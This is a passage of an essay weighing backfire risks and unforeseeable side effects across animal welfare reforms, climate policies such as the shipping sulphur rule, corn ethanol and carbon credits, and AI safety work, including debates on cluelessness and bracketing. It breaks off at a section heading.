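People who want to eat less meat to help the climate often start with beef. Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact* (2024) estimates that swapping a beef burger for a chicken one cuts the meal's carbon footprint by around 80%. But a cow provides about 360 kg of meat and a chicken about 1.7 kg, so a tonne of beef takes about 2.8 cows and a tonne of chicken about 588 chickens. If people give up a tonne of beef and eat 5 kg more chicken, farmers kill slightly more animals.

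Counting deaths exaggerates the difference, because farmed chickens live for only about six weeks. If a beef cow lives for 18 months, a tonne of beef takes about 4 years of cow life and a tonne of chicken takes about 68 years of chicken life. Switching completely from beef to chicken would then increase suffering unless a cow suffers at least 16 times as much per day as a chicken. Chickens probably suffer more per day than cows, since nearly all chickens live on factory farms and cattle usually have better conditions.

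Whether people make this switch seems to depend on why they give up beef. *Five insights from farm animal economics* (Gould, 2025) reports that when the Danish municipality of Aarhus tested a carbon tax on food in 2022, beef purchases fell by 40% but demand for chicken and pork rose. Denmark's planned national tax covers cows, sheep and pigs but not chicken or fish. *A Tax on Meat* (Environmental Law Institute) cites an estimate that a 1% rise in the price of American beef would lead farmers to raise at least 12 million more chickens a year, about 0.13% of American chicken production.

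A tax that also covers chicken could have the opposite effect. Zeijmans (2024) modelled a carbon tax in the United States and found that people would eat less beef, pork, chicken and farmed fish, because the higher price of chicken would outweigh the switch from beef. When another researcher ran the same model with older estimates of how shoppers respond to prices, consumption of chicken and pork rose. That researcher had more confidence in Zeijmans's figures, but the predicted effect on animals can easily reverse depending on which estimates are used.

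According to *Solutions to the small body problem*, people in the UK ate 37% less red meat and nearly 10% more white meat in 2019 than in 2009. Some of them may have replaced red meat with chicken, but chicken might have become more popular even if they hadn't cut back on red meat.

Faunalytics' *Quantifying The Small Body Problem*, published in 2025, combined studies of attempts to get people to eat fewer animal products, from leaflets to university courses. On average, people did not eat more chicken or fish afterwards, but they did not eat less meat either, so the average is weak evidence of what people do when they give up beef. The results varied widely, and a few attempts increased consumption of small animals. Changing menus and shop displays to favour plant-based food looked safer, because it reduced that consumption.

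Fishing limits can have a similar effect. Gould notes that since the 1990s the wild catch has stagnated while fish farming has more than tripled, so people who limit fishing to reduce suffering may only replace wild-caught fish with farmed ones. Limits can also increase the catch in the long run. Norway and Russia cut their cod quotas in the Barents Sea in the 1990s, the stock recovered, and by the 2010s fishers were catching two to three times as much cod as before the cut.

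### Taking hens out of cages

Most of the world's laying hens live in cages that give each bird less space than a sheet of A4 paper. Campaigners have persuaded many companies to buy cage-free eggs instead. These often come from *aviaries*, large indoor barns where hens can walk around, perch and use nests.

Researchers at the Welfare Footprint Project estimated how much pain this change prevents:

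1. They listed the main harms to hens, such as broken bones, pecking injuries and having nowhere to nest.
2. For each harm, they estimated how long the pain lasts and how intense it is. Hens can mostly ignore "annoying" pain. "Hurtful" pain is on their minds most of the time, and "disabling" pain prevents all enjoyment.
3. They multiplied the time by the share of hens affected. If a condition causes 10 hours of disabling pain and affects 70% of hens, the average hen has 7 hours of it.

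According to *Welfare Footprint Project*, a summary of the research of the same name, an aviary spares the average hen about 4,645 hours (194 days) of annoying pain, 2,313 hours (96 days) of hurtful pain and 275 hours (11 days) of disabling pain compared with a conventional cage. A hen's laying life is 280 to 420 days.

These figures depend on judgements about what hens feel. Fractures of the keel, a bone in the chest, are more common in aviaries than in cages, and much of the reduction in disabling pain comes from giving hens somewhere to nest. The benefit would be smaller if fractures hurt more than the researchers assumed, or if hens care less about nests. The researchers chose cautious figures to produce a minimum estimate, and people can change the assumptions online. More than 60 scientists are contributing to a book that will update the analysis and extend it to cover hens' lives from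 hatchery to slaughter.

Death rates are easier to measure than pain. *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso, 2021) combined data on 176 million hens in 16 countries. In aviaries, the share of hens that died by 60 weeks of age fell by an average of 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points a year as farmers gained experience. In the most recent data, 3% to 5% of hens died in every system, with no significant difference between cages and aviaries. The data came mostly from western Europe and North America, and farmers may overlook some dead birds in an aviary. All three researchers also work on the Welfare Footprint analysis, so its results and this paper's are not fully independent.

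*Flock Factors Correlated with Elevated Mortality in Non-Beak Trimmed Aviary-Housed Layers* reports that Norwegian death rates in 2019 were still higher in aviaries (3.44%) than in enriched cages (1.96%), which are roomier than conventional cages and have perches and nests. Even if aviaries do cause about 1.5 extra deaths per 100 hens, the other hens could benefit enough to make up for those deaths.

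PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026) disagrees, arguing that cage-free systems have brought only minimal improvements and some new problems, and that marketing has led shoppers to imagine happy hens. If shoppers buy more eggs or lose interest in further reform as a result, some of the benefit is lost. This resembles the criticism that safety work makes AI companies look responsible.

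Many advocates nonetheless consider cage-free campaigns relatively safe, because they change little besides conditions inside farms. A company's pledge not to sell eggs from caged hens also applies wherever the eggs come from, whereas national laws and local campaigns can push production abroad. British chicken imports almost doubled between 2012 and 2022, as campaigners blocked new chicken farms while demand kept growing. Some of the imports came from Brazil and Thailand, which Gould says have no welfare regulations.

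But cage-free farming can also affect the animals living on the land used to grow feed. Hens that move around more usually need more feed, so farmers need more land. *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production* (Martinic, Magrin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing the same number of eggs. *100% organic free-range egg production could have negative consequences for climate* (Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, 2026) reports that if every British hen were free-range or organic, emissions would rise by 60% and land use would almost double. The data are from 2009 and 2010, and an industry that used only indoor aviaries would need less land than this.

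### Making windows visible to birds

Collisions with windows may kill more than a billion birds a year in North America. Glass with visible dots or stripes prevents many of these deaths, and at least 22 cities, including New York and Washington, have passed rules on bird-safe glass.

It is hard to say how much this helps even the birds. Some die almost at once when they hit a window, while others suffer from their injuries for hours or weeks. A bird that avoids the window may live another year or two, and then probably be killed by a predator. If that death is much worse than the collision would have been, the extra time might not make up for it. Biologists could learn a lot about this by studying how birds die.

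The effects on other animals are harder to study. If a bird lives another 18 months and eats 50 insects a day (an invented figure), it will eat about 27,000 insects. Some of them would soon have died anyway, and other insects may breed to replace them. If food limits the number of birds, saving one may mean that another starves, so the number of insects hardly changes. In that case, the benefit to birds is also smaller than it seems.

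The only study that has directly examined whether collisions reduce bird populations found no detectable effect. Other experts dispute the result because the data are biased, for example by differences in how much effort people put into surveying each population.

### When insects outweigh everything else

Bird-safe glass affects insects because the birds it saves eat them, while most farm reforms affect insects and other small animals by changing how land is used. When farmers grow more or less feed, they change how many ants, termites, mites and worms live in the soil, and each hectare contains enormous numbers of them.

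One analyst estimated that each year a hen spends in a barn or aviary instead of a cage changes the total time lived by ants and termites by 2,600 to 27,000 years. The figure depends on what kind of land the extra crops needed replace. How much this matters depends on whether insects can feel anything, and how strongly.

A hen has about 221 million neurons, roughly 2,460 times as many as an ant's 90,000. Suppose an animal's moral weight is proportional to nᵏ, where n is its number of neurons and k is an exponent that people have to guess. The table shows the result for a change of 10,000 insect-years. The figures depend on the assumptions that termites can be treated like ants and that, moral weight aside, a year of life matters as much to an insect as a year out of a cage does to a hen.

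| Value of k | Ants that count as much as one hen | Effect on insects, relative to the benefit to one hen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 times as large |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 times as large |
| 1 | 2,460 | 4 times as large |
| 2 | 6 million | 0.002 times as large |

No experiment can determine k, yet it decides whether the insects are almost irrelevant or matter thousands of times more than the hen.

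It is also unclear whether the effect on insects is good or bad. If most insects have lives full of hunger and early death, having fewer of them might be an improvement. *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* puts the chance that these soil animals have bad lives on balance at between 55% and 59%. If the chance is also 55% for ants and termites, and good and bad lives are equally intense, the two possibilities mostly cancel out, leaving a tenth of the full effect. With k at 0.5, that is still 20 times the benefit to the hen. A reform that adds insects would then do harm overall, but if the chance of a bad life were 45%, the same reform would do a great deal of good.

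Nobody knows whether the reform adds insects. Cage-free eggs cost more, so people buy fewer of them. After allowing for this, the analyst estimated that the reform would reduce farmland rather than increase it. Farmland may also hold more or fewer ants than the grassland or forest it replaces. Because so many steps are uncertain, the analyst concluded that chicken reforms could easily increase or decrease total welfare.

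People can avoid this conclusion by giving insects almost no weight, and many do. But they need a reason for choosing a high value of k besides the convenient answer it gives.

### Choosing reforms that survive the doubts

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that nobody can foresee the total effects of AI safety work, but thinks some work for animals can still pass a demanding test. DiGiovanni's *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* (2025) advises charities to list the main ways an intervention could backfire, then check whether it still does good under every reasonable set of assumptions.

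He illustrates this with an imaginary chicken reform that raises prices, so some people switch to fish and shrimp. For each year of chicken suffering it affects, the reform might prevent 5% to 30% of that suffering but add 0.5% to 25% of a year of suffering among farmed fish and shrimp. The net effect could therefore range from reducing suffering by 29.5% of a year (30 − 0.5) to increasing it by 20% of a year (25 − 5). DiGiovanni thinks the choice between these figures is arbitrary, so the reform fails the test.

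Someone who judges the reform by its average effect would disagree. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two values are independent, the reform reduces suffering by 4.75% of a year on average, with about a one-in-three chance of doing harm. Many funders would accept those odds. DiGiovanni would answer, as he does about AI safety, that nobody can justify such probabilities.

Charities that keep updating their best guesses may also have to keep switching sides, because a small piece of new evidence can turn an expected benefit close to zero into an expected harm. A group that supported bird-safe glass in March, opposed it in April and supported it again in May would achieve little and lose its supporters.

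DiGiovanni prefers interventions that work quickly through simple mechanisms and have results people can check. His tentative favourite is killing farmed insects and other invertebrates more humanely, for instance by grinding insects so that they die faster. Insect farms use little land, and if the reform raises prices, buyers will probably switch to larger animals, so fewer animals will die. Changing only how the animals are killed is also less likely to make farming more efficient by accident.

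Even this may do harm. Botched stunning can cause more pain than it prevents, and the analyst who studied soil animals does not know whether stunning farmed shrimp does more good than harm once effects on soil animals are included. DiGiovanni avoids some of these worries by ignoring effects whose direction nobody can judge, so that they don't override a clear benefit. His critics find it hard to say which effects qualify. If an advocate for bird-safe glass can ignore the insects and count only the birds, a pesticide company could use the same reasoning to count only the farmers.

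One participant in the debate tested the idea with a choice between a deal that pays $1 and a deal that pays $20 plus a share in a friend's business. The share could bring anything from a $1,000 loss to a $1,000 gain, with no way to estimate the odds. Someone who sets aside what they cannot judge would take the $20 deal, while someone who wants to be sure of doing some good would take the $1. The participant felt torn, and a reader who leaned towards the $20 deal admitted that it felt strange to ignore the business share, which mattered most.

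Other advocates look for changes that leave the number of wild animals the same, such as stunning wild-caught fish before slaughter or controlling rats with contraceptives instead of poison. They argue that a small, certain improvement is better than a large gamble. Few projects in any cause would meet this standard, and the main objection to it is that it rules out the most ambitious goals. If people stopped eating meat, farmers would abandon huge areas of pasture and cropland, and nobody knows whether the animals that moved in would have good lives.

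## Climate: measures that warmed, failed or were feared to backfire

Researchers can compare most side effects of climate policies in tonnes of carbon dioxide or degrees of warming, although they still have to estimate what would have happened without each policy. Some well-meant measures have probably warmed the planet, and others have cut emissions far less than their supporters claimed.

### Cleaner air removes some cooling

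Burning coal and heavy oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms tiny particles in the air. These damage people's hearts and lungs, but they also reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. *What are the causes of recent record-high global temperatures?* (Hausfather, 2025) estimates that the particles have masked about a third of human-caused warming. Cleaning the air removes some of this cooling.

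In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization cut the maximum sulphur content of ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, mainly to protect people's health. Sofiev, Winebrake and colleagues (2018), in *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs*, used tracking data from more than 65,000 ships to model air pollution in 2020 with and without the rule, then applied earlier findings on how pollution affects death rates. They estimated that the rule would reduce early deaths caused by ship pollution from about 403,000 to about 266,000 a year, preventing 137,000 (95% confidence interval 74,000 to 200,000). More than 97% of the prevented deaths would be in Asia, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The number of children with asthma caused by shipping would fall from 14 million to 6.4 million.

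Sofiev and colleagues also warned that the rule would remove about 80% of the cooling from ships' pollution. It was therefore clear in advance that the rule would have a warming side effect, but its size is still in dispute.

Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues (*Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions*, 2025) ran a climate model 18 times with the cut in sulphur and compared each run with a matching one without it. Average warming over 2020–2040 was 0.03 °C, with a range of −0.09 to 0.19 °C. The range includes zero because natural variation in temperature makes such a small effect hard to detect. The researchers could get either 0.05 °C of warming or 0.05 °C of cooling, depending on which 10 of the 18 runs they chose.

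Hausfather reports that seven of eight studies estimated that the shipping rule caused 0.03 to 0.08 °C of warming. The eighth, led by the former NASA scientist James Hansen, estimated 0.2 °C, which would explain nearly all the unusual heat of recent years.

The agreement among the seven may be misleading if their models share a mistake. Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* that most recent models assume the sulphate particles leaving ships' funnels are larger than measurements suggest. A tonne of sulphur makes many more small particles than large ones, and more particles make brighter clouds. With the usual assumptions, they found that the rule trapped an extra 0.10 watts per square metre, about as much as three years' growth in carbon dioxide. With smaller particles the figure was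 0.19 to 0.31, and with a larger share of the sulphur leaving the funnel as particles it reached 0.41. In the published reviews, one referee thought the conclusion too strong for a study of a single model. Another, Robert Wood, recommended publication with few changes but doubted that the results would be the same in a model that represented ships' plumes more realistically.

Even if everyone agreed about the warming, they would have to weigh it against the lives saved. If the rule saves 137,000 lives a year and adds 0.05 °C, each degree of warming would have to kill about 2.7 million people a year to cancel the benefit. If the rule adds 0.2 °C, about 700,000 deaths a year per degree would be enough. This rough comparison counts only deaths and assumes they rise in proportion to warming, but it shows why the size of the side effect matters even when its direction is known.

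China's clean-up was larger. It has cut the country's sulphur dioxide emissions by roughly 75% since about 2010. Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*, used eight climate models, each run 10 times with strong controls on East Asian air pollution and 10 times with weak ones. They compared temperatures in the simulated years when the emissions gap between the two sets of runs matched China's real cut. They found that the cut warmed the planet by 0.07 °C, give or take 0.05 °C. One model showed 0.15 °C of warming and another 0.02 °C of cooling, mainly because they represent clouds over the North Pacific differently.

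According to Samset and colleagues, the clean-up of East Asia's air may have added up to 0.05 °C per decade to global warming since 2010. The rate of warming rose from 0.18 to 0.25 °C per decade over that time, after allowing for natural variation, so the clean-up could explain most of the acceleration. Hausfather attributes about a quarter of all warming since 2007 to falling sulphur dioxide emissions worldwide. Greenhouse gases had already committed the planet to this warming, but the pollution had been hiding it.

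### Corn ethanol and ploughed grassland

Corn takes carbon dioxide out of the air as it grows, which offsets the carbon dioxide released by burning ethanol made from it. But if demand for ethanol raises crop prices, farmers plough up grassland, which releases carbon from plants and soil. In 2008 Timothy Searchinger and colleagues estimated in *Science* that, when such land is counted worldwide, corn ethanol nearly doubles emissions over 30 years compared with petrol, instead of cutting them by 20%.

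The US Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress greatly expanded in 2007, requires fuel companies to use biofuels, and most of what they use is corn ethanol. Ethanol from new production plants must cause at least 20% less greenhouse gas emissions than petrol. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected that corn ethanol from such plants would just meet this target by 2022, counting emissions from converting land to crops. The agency expected nearly all the conversion to happen abroad.

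*Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the expanded policy raised corn prices by about 31% between 2008 and 2016, with a range of 5% to 70%. Based on how farmers respond to prices, it calculated that the United States had 2.1 million more hectares of cropland than it would otherwise have had. The carbon this land lost, or failed to store because farmers kept ploughing it, was estimated at about 398 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Spread over 30 years of extra ethanol, and with emissions from extra fertiliser included, this came to 38.7 grams per megajoule of fuel. The EPA had expected American land use to reduce emissions by 3.8 grams per megajoule.

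Lark and colleagues put their figure into three existing estimates of ethanol's total emissions.

| Source of the original estimate | Ethanol compared with petrol, originally | With the new figure for American land |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | 21% lower | 24% higher |
| California's fuel standard | 24% lower | 13% higher |
| Argonne National Laboratory | 42% lower | 3% lower |

The first and last rows differ almost entirely because of land outside the United States. The EPA attributes 30.1 grams per megajoule to foreign land conversion, and Argonne attributes 5.4. Whether ethanol is worse than petrol therefore depends partly on how farmers in other countries respond to American corn prices, which Lark and colleagues did not study.

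Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022) argued in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”* that the new figure was too high. Two of the seven critics work at Argonne, whose estimate is the most favourable to ethanol. Lark and colleagues replied in *Lark Response to Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US RFS” Study* that the critics had misunderstood their methods.

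The US Department of Agriculture sided with the critics in its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), which examined land from a programme that pays farmers to leave fields under grass, usually for 10 to 15 years. When a farmer ploughs such a field again, it cannot lose more carbon than it gained while it rested. Lark and colleagues' figures imply a loss of about 73 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, so a field rested for 15 years would have had to gain nearly 5 tonnes per acre each year. The department estimates the gain at about 0.4 tonnes. It concluded that Lark and colleagues had treated recently rested fields as if they were old grassland.

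This is a strong objection, but some fields had rested for longer, and other researchers think the department's method underestimates how much carbon the fields store. The department also exists partly to help farmers, who sell a lot of corn to ethanol plants.

If the land lost only a tenth as much carbon as Lark and colleagues estimated, ethanol would be about 4% better than petrol on the EPA's figures and about 32% better on Argonne's. Taheripour and colleagues also say the study counted some fertiliser emissions twice. Removing all the fertiliser emissions that Lark and colleagues added would make ethanol about 14% better on the EPA's figures, still short of the legal target. Scientists could settle much of the argument about American soil by taking more samples, but they could not learn from those samples what farmers would have planted without the policy.

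### Carbon credits that permit more emissions

A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air, for example by protecting a forest. The buyer can count that tonne against its own emissions. The seller therefore has to show that the forest would have disappeared without the money, and has a financial reason to exaggerate the threat.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed studies of projects that had issued carbon credits for almost a billion tonnes. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real emission reductions. The share was 11% for efficient cooking stoves, 25% for preventing deforestation and 68% for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that some chemical plants produce as waste. Changes in how Americans manage forests had no statistically significant effect. Neither did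 Chinese wind farms, because developers would probably have built them anyway.

For forests, researchers can use satellite images to compare a protected area with similar areas that have no project. Thales West and colleagues did this for 26 projects in six countries and reported in *Science* in 2023 that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. Defenders of the projects replied that the comparison areas were badly matched. The images show how many trees remain, but researchers have to choose which unprotected forest best represents what would have happened without the project.

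Whether credits help or harm the climate depends on what the buyer would have done without them. A worthless credit does harm when it replaces a real cut. Suppose a factory has to reduce its emissions by 100 tonnes and instead buys 100 credits, of which 16 are genuine. Emissions are then 84 tonnes higher than if the factory had made the cut itself. But if a traveller who would have flown anyway buys the same credits, the purchase lowers emissions by 16 tonnes.

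The Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, let countries meet their emissions targets using credits from projects in other industrialised countries. In 2015 the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated that about three-quarters of these credits might not represent real reductions, and that using them might have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. The same year, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in *Nature Climate Change* that some Russian plants had produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

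### Cooling the planet on purpose

Some scientists want to study whether aircraft could cool the planet by releasing reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. This form of *solar geoengineering* would cool the planet in the same way as sulphur from ships, but the particles would stay up for about a year instead of days.

One danger is *termination shock*. If countries kept emitting greenhouse gases while releasing particles to offset the warming, and then stopped releasing them, much of the offset warming would arrive within a decade or two. Andy Jones and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 11 climate models. They let carbon dioxide rise by 1% a year and cancelled the warming for 50 years by dimming the simulated sun. When they stopped the dimming, temperatures rose rapidly in every model. Researchers broadly accept the physics but disagree about how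 likely a sudden stop is. In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that countries would have several months to resume releasing particles before much warming occurred, and a strong reason to keep spare equipment. They also thought countries could end the programme safely by phasing it out over decades.

The other fear is that research on geoengineering will weaken people's will to cut emissions. Critics of AI safety work similarly say that it legitimizes a race. In both cases, the fear is that a possible remedy will make a dangerous activity seem more acceptable, and this harm can begin before anyone knows whether the remedy works. This is also a form of risk compensation, except that people take more risk because of protection that may never arrive.

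Researchers have tested part of this fear on the public. In a 2014 British survey experiment, Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon found that people who doubted climate change were more likely to say that geoengineering would make them less motivated to change their own behaviour. But people may not act as they predict. Christine Merk and colleagues offered more than 650 people in Germany the chance to buy carbon offsets. Those who had learned about geoengineering bought more than those who had not, perhaps because it alarmed them. The offsets may have done little for the climate, but buying them showed that people were willing to pay.

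How people hear about geoengineering also seems to matter. In a 2019 American experiment, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues described it to different groups as a major solution, a small part of the answer or a disaster. Describing it as a major solution or a disaster reduced support for cutting emissions, while describing it as a small part of the answer made no difference. If that result is reliable, both scientists who exaggerate geoengineering's promise and critics who exaggerate its dangers may do harm.

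The fear can do harm even if it is mistaken. Talbot Andrews and colleagues had volunteers play a game in which a group had to prevent a climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to other measures. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they often avoided it, even though using it would have left everyone better off.

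None of these experiments included an oil company or a government deciding whether to pass a carbon tax. An oil company has far more to gain from delay than ordinary people reading a page about geoengineering, who have little to gain. The experiments are good evidence that just hearing about a remedy doesn't always make people careless, but weak evidence about whether powerful organisations would use it as an excuse for delay.

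### Answers that came after the policy

Several of these disputes have narrowed because temperature, forest cover and soil carbon can be measured, but the measurements often came too late to guide the original decision. Farmers had been ploughing up grassland under the expanded ethanol policy for more than a decade when Lark and colleagues published their study. Buyers had already used Kyoto credits to meet their targets when researchers questioned the credits. The warming from cleaner shipping fuel may not peak until around 2029, according to Watson-Parris and colleagues.

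Answers that come late can still improve the next decision. A government can stop accepting a type of carbon credit that rarely represents a real cut in emissions, or combine cleaner fuel with faster cuts in greenhouse gases. Progress has been slowest on questions about how people respond, which better thermometers and satellites cannot answer on their own. Examples include what foreign farmers would have planted and whether a government would use geoengineering as an excuse for delay.

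## Is AI safety more uncertain than other causes?

People who defend AI safety work often reply that nobody can foresee the total effect of a bed net or a carbon tax either. According to this *parity reply*, if unknown side effects were a good reason to give up AI safety, they would also be a good reason to give up global health and nearly everything else.

Rohin Shah and Holden Karnofsky both used malaria nets to argue that the problem is general, and some philosophers agree. Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that indirect effects are so important and so hard to foresee that they cast doubt on many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed. DiGiovanni's argument is just as general. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, divided it into five premises for the August essay competition, none of which mentioned AI.

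People often dismiss wild animal welfare because ecosystems seem too complex to improve. A November 2025 essay argues that the cause looks unusually hopeless only because people hold it to a stricter standard. They ask how bird-safe glass would affect every insect and scavenger, but not how a health programme or an AI law would. The essay describes four ways of dealing with side effects and argues that none of them, if applied consistently, makes wild animal welfare a worse bet than health or AI safety.

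### Four ways of dealing with side effects

Most often, people consider only the effects on the intended beneficiaries. Someone assessing a health programme in Malawi estimates its effects on Malawians and ignores the possibility that it will put farmers in a neighbouring country out of business. Someone assessing a law to slow AI development in the United States may worry that China will take the lead, but will rarely ask how the delay would affect wild animals, although very powerful AI will change mining and land use. Supporters of this approach say that people have used it for generations and it hasn't backfired. The essay responds that this may be true for humans, but that progress in human health could well have harmed animals.

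This approach reduces uncertainty about health work more than about AI safety. A donor who considers only the people who receive bed nets can use trials to answer most of the remaining questions. A funder of the AI law still has to worry that it might make the race with China more reckless, which would endanger the same people the law is meant to protect.

Another way is to consider everyone but set aside any effects that nobody can judge to be good or bad. For nets, this leaves the children saved and perhaps the extra animals people will eat. For AI safety, the result depends on whether anyone can tell if the work raises or lowers the chance of a catastrophe. If someone can, they may count the benefit to people alive today and set aside the effects on later centuries. If nobody can, only minor benefits remain, such as chatbots that make up fewer facts.

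Other people try to assign a probability to everything. AI safety researchers are unusually comfortable with this in principle, but one commenter who works in the field had hardly ever seen a detailed estimate. The commenter gave the example of a calculation of the value of donating to a congressional candidate, which counted government action on AI safety as a benefit without considering that new laws might backfire by polarising the issue. To be consistent, someone funding an AI policy fellowship would also have to estimate the chance that the fellows will pass laws that harm animals. GiveWell's estimate of the harm from net fishing is closer to a full accounting of this kind.

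The last approach is to look for actions with few side effects, such as killing animals less painfully without changing how many there are. Saving children's lives fails this test, and so does anything that changes when powerful AI arrives. Some small technical projects might pass, such as fixing a fault in a monitoring tool that a company already uses, but most of the field's larger goals would not.

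### Bracketing

Setting aside unknown effects can look like an excuse for ignoring inconvenient ones. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to give the practice a rigorous basis. They illustrate the problem with a choice between donating to a malaria charity and to one that grants wishes to very ill children. The table shows the value of each donation to the people it affects.

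| Who is affected | Malaria nets | Granting a wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Very ill child | 0 | 1 |
| Future people, if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
| Future people, if resources last | 50 | 50 |

Suppose the chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish. Nets save lives, which might increase the population and make a shortage more likely, so the chance with nets is somewhere between 30% and 80%. The total expected value of the wish is 6, while that of the nets is anywhere from −60 to 15, so the donor cannot tell which is better.

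*Bracketing* means leaving out the future people, because the donor cannot tell which option is better for them. The nets then win by 10 to 1. In the version that Kollin and colleagues prefer, the donor follows three steps:

1. Find every group of beneficiaries for which the comparison gives a clear answer, whichever probability in the range is right.
2. Keep only the groups that would no longer give a clear answer if anyone else joined them.
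3. Choose an option if it is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none.

A simpler version compares the options for each person separately and leaves out anyone for whom the comparison is unclear. Kollin and colleagues reject it because of cases like this one. Option A gives one unit to Ann and 10 to either Bob or Carol, and nobody has any idea how likely each is to get it. Option B gives Ann nothing and 20 to whichever of Bob and Carol would have missed out under A. The total is always 11 under A and 20 under B. But the comparison is clear only for Ann, who does better under A, so the simpler version recommends A.

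*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends that recommendation on the grounds that Ann could object to B, while neither Bob nor Carol has a clear reason to object to A. A judge of the essay competition found this case compelling but pointed out that actions change who will be born, so huge numbers of possible people have a clear reason to prefer whichever option would let them exist. Counting them all brings back the uncertainty that bracketing was supposed to remove. Grouping effects by regions of space and time instead of by person may avoid this problem, but regions do not seem to matter morally.

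Bracketing has other problems. Impartial Partially quotes one of its authors, DiGiovanni, who had earlier worried that people can divide up effects in whatever way suits them. A donor could count only the lives that nets clearly save, or could equally count only the harm of making some vast, happy future less likely and set aside the lives saved. Impartial Partially replies that people are a natural unit, so the donor should consider all the effects on each person together.

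Bracketing can also make an important choice depend on a trivial effect. Suppose a sniper might hit a terrorist or a child and has no idea how to weigh the two possibilities, but knows that firing will hurt her shoulder. Under bracketing, she should not fire, because it would hurt her shoulder. Bracketing can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may leave out different beneficiaries. Kollin and colleagues show that someone who compares whole plans instead of single choices can avoid losses from such cycles.

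They think bracketing favours causes with nearer benefits over attempts to improve the distant future. To show how such attempts can backfire, they cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who notes that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and that research on dangerous viruses could help people make weapons. One reader objected that AI might soon kill the people who receive bed nets, so some benefits of AI safety are near. DiGiovanni answered that this supports AI safety work only if someone can show that a particular project makes such a catastrophe less likely.

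Bracketing may not clearly favour nets either. Nets are better for the children they save, but may be worse for the animals those children later eat. If nobody can weigh the two groups against each other, bracketing gives no answer.

### When the harm falls on the target

Most of the disputed harms of bed nets affect something other than the children the nets protect, such as fish, farmed animals or a clinic that loses government money. Critics of AI safety work often argue that it raises the chance of catastrophe, which it is supposed to lower. A company may decide to release a model because a test missed a danger, and a better training method may lead to more dangerous models sooner. This is the most important difference between the two causes, because even a funder who ignores every other side effect does not know whether AI safety work does more good than harm.

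Defenders can answer that work on other causes also backfires. Some carbon credits probably raised emissions, and people who replace beef with chicken may increase animal suffering. Families that use their malaria nets for fishing may sleep under them less often. But researchers have some chance of discovering such harm because they can measure emissions and count deaths, whereas they cannot count the catastrophes that an AI safety test prevented or caused.

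Good and bad effects are easier to compare when both fall on the outcome the work targets. Someone weighing saved children against farmed chickens has to decide how much a chicken matters. A safety test's good and bad effects are both changes in the chance of catastrophe, so a funder can subtract one from the other, though both are hard to estimate.

### Three other differences

Trials have shown that bed nets save children's lives, but no trial has shown that AI safety work makes a catastrophe less likely. Defenders reply that nobody can run a trial on an event that has never happened, and that requiring one would also rule out work to prevent nuclear war. This explains why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't provide other evidence that the work helps. Defenders can also point to smaller effects that researchers have measured. For example, InstructGPT made up information about half as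 often as GPT-3. Such results show that researchers can change how models behave, but leave open how companies respond.

The possible harm from AI safety work is also larger and harder to reverse. A malaria charity that finds people fishing with its bed nets can change its next campaign, but nobody can recover from human extinction. The chance to correct mistakes can be worth a lot. Suppose a project does either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm every year for 10 years, with equal chances. If a funder has to commit to all 10 years, the expected benefit is zero. If the funder learns the answer after one year and can stop a harmful project then, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 units of good.

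Defenders of AI safety work answer that inaction can be irreversible too. If the work would have prevented extinction, nobody can correct the mistake of abandoning it. But projects still have an advantage when their funders can find out early that something has gone wrong.

AI safety projects may also be more likely to fail together than malaria net campaigns. If nets arrive late in one country, a campaign in another can still succeed, but many AI safety projects would fail if companies ignored test results. Defenders can reply that net campaigns also share assumptions, such as that mosquitoes will not become too resistant to the insecticide. They can add that people in AI safety often pursue opposing strategies, with some working inside frontier companies and others campaigning to stop them. If helping the companies turns out to be a mistake, the campaigners have probably done some good.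 This spreads the risk, but it also limits the benefit, since each group may undo some of the other's work.

### Doubts about whether the future is good

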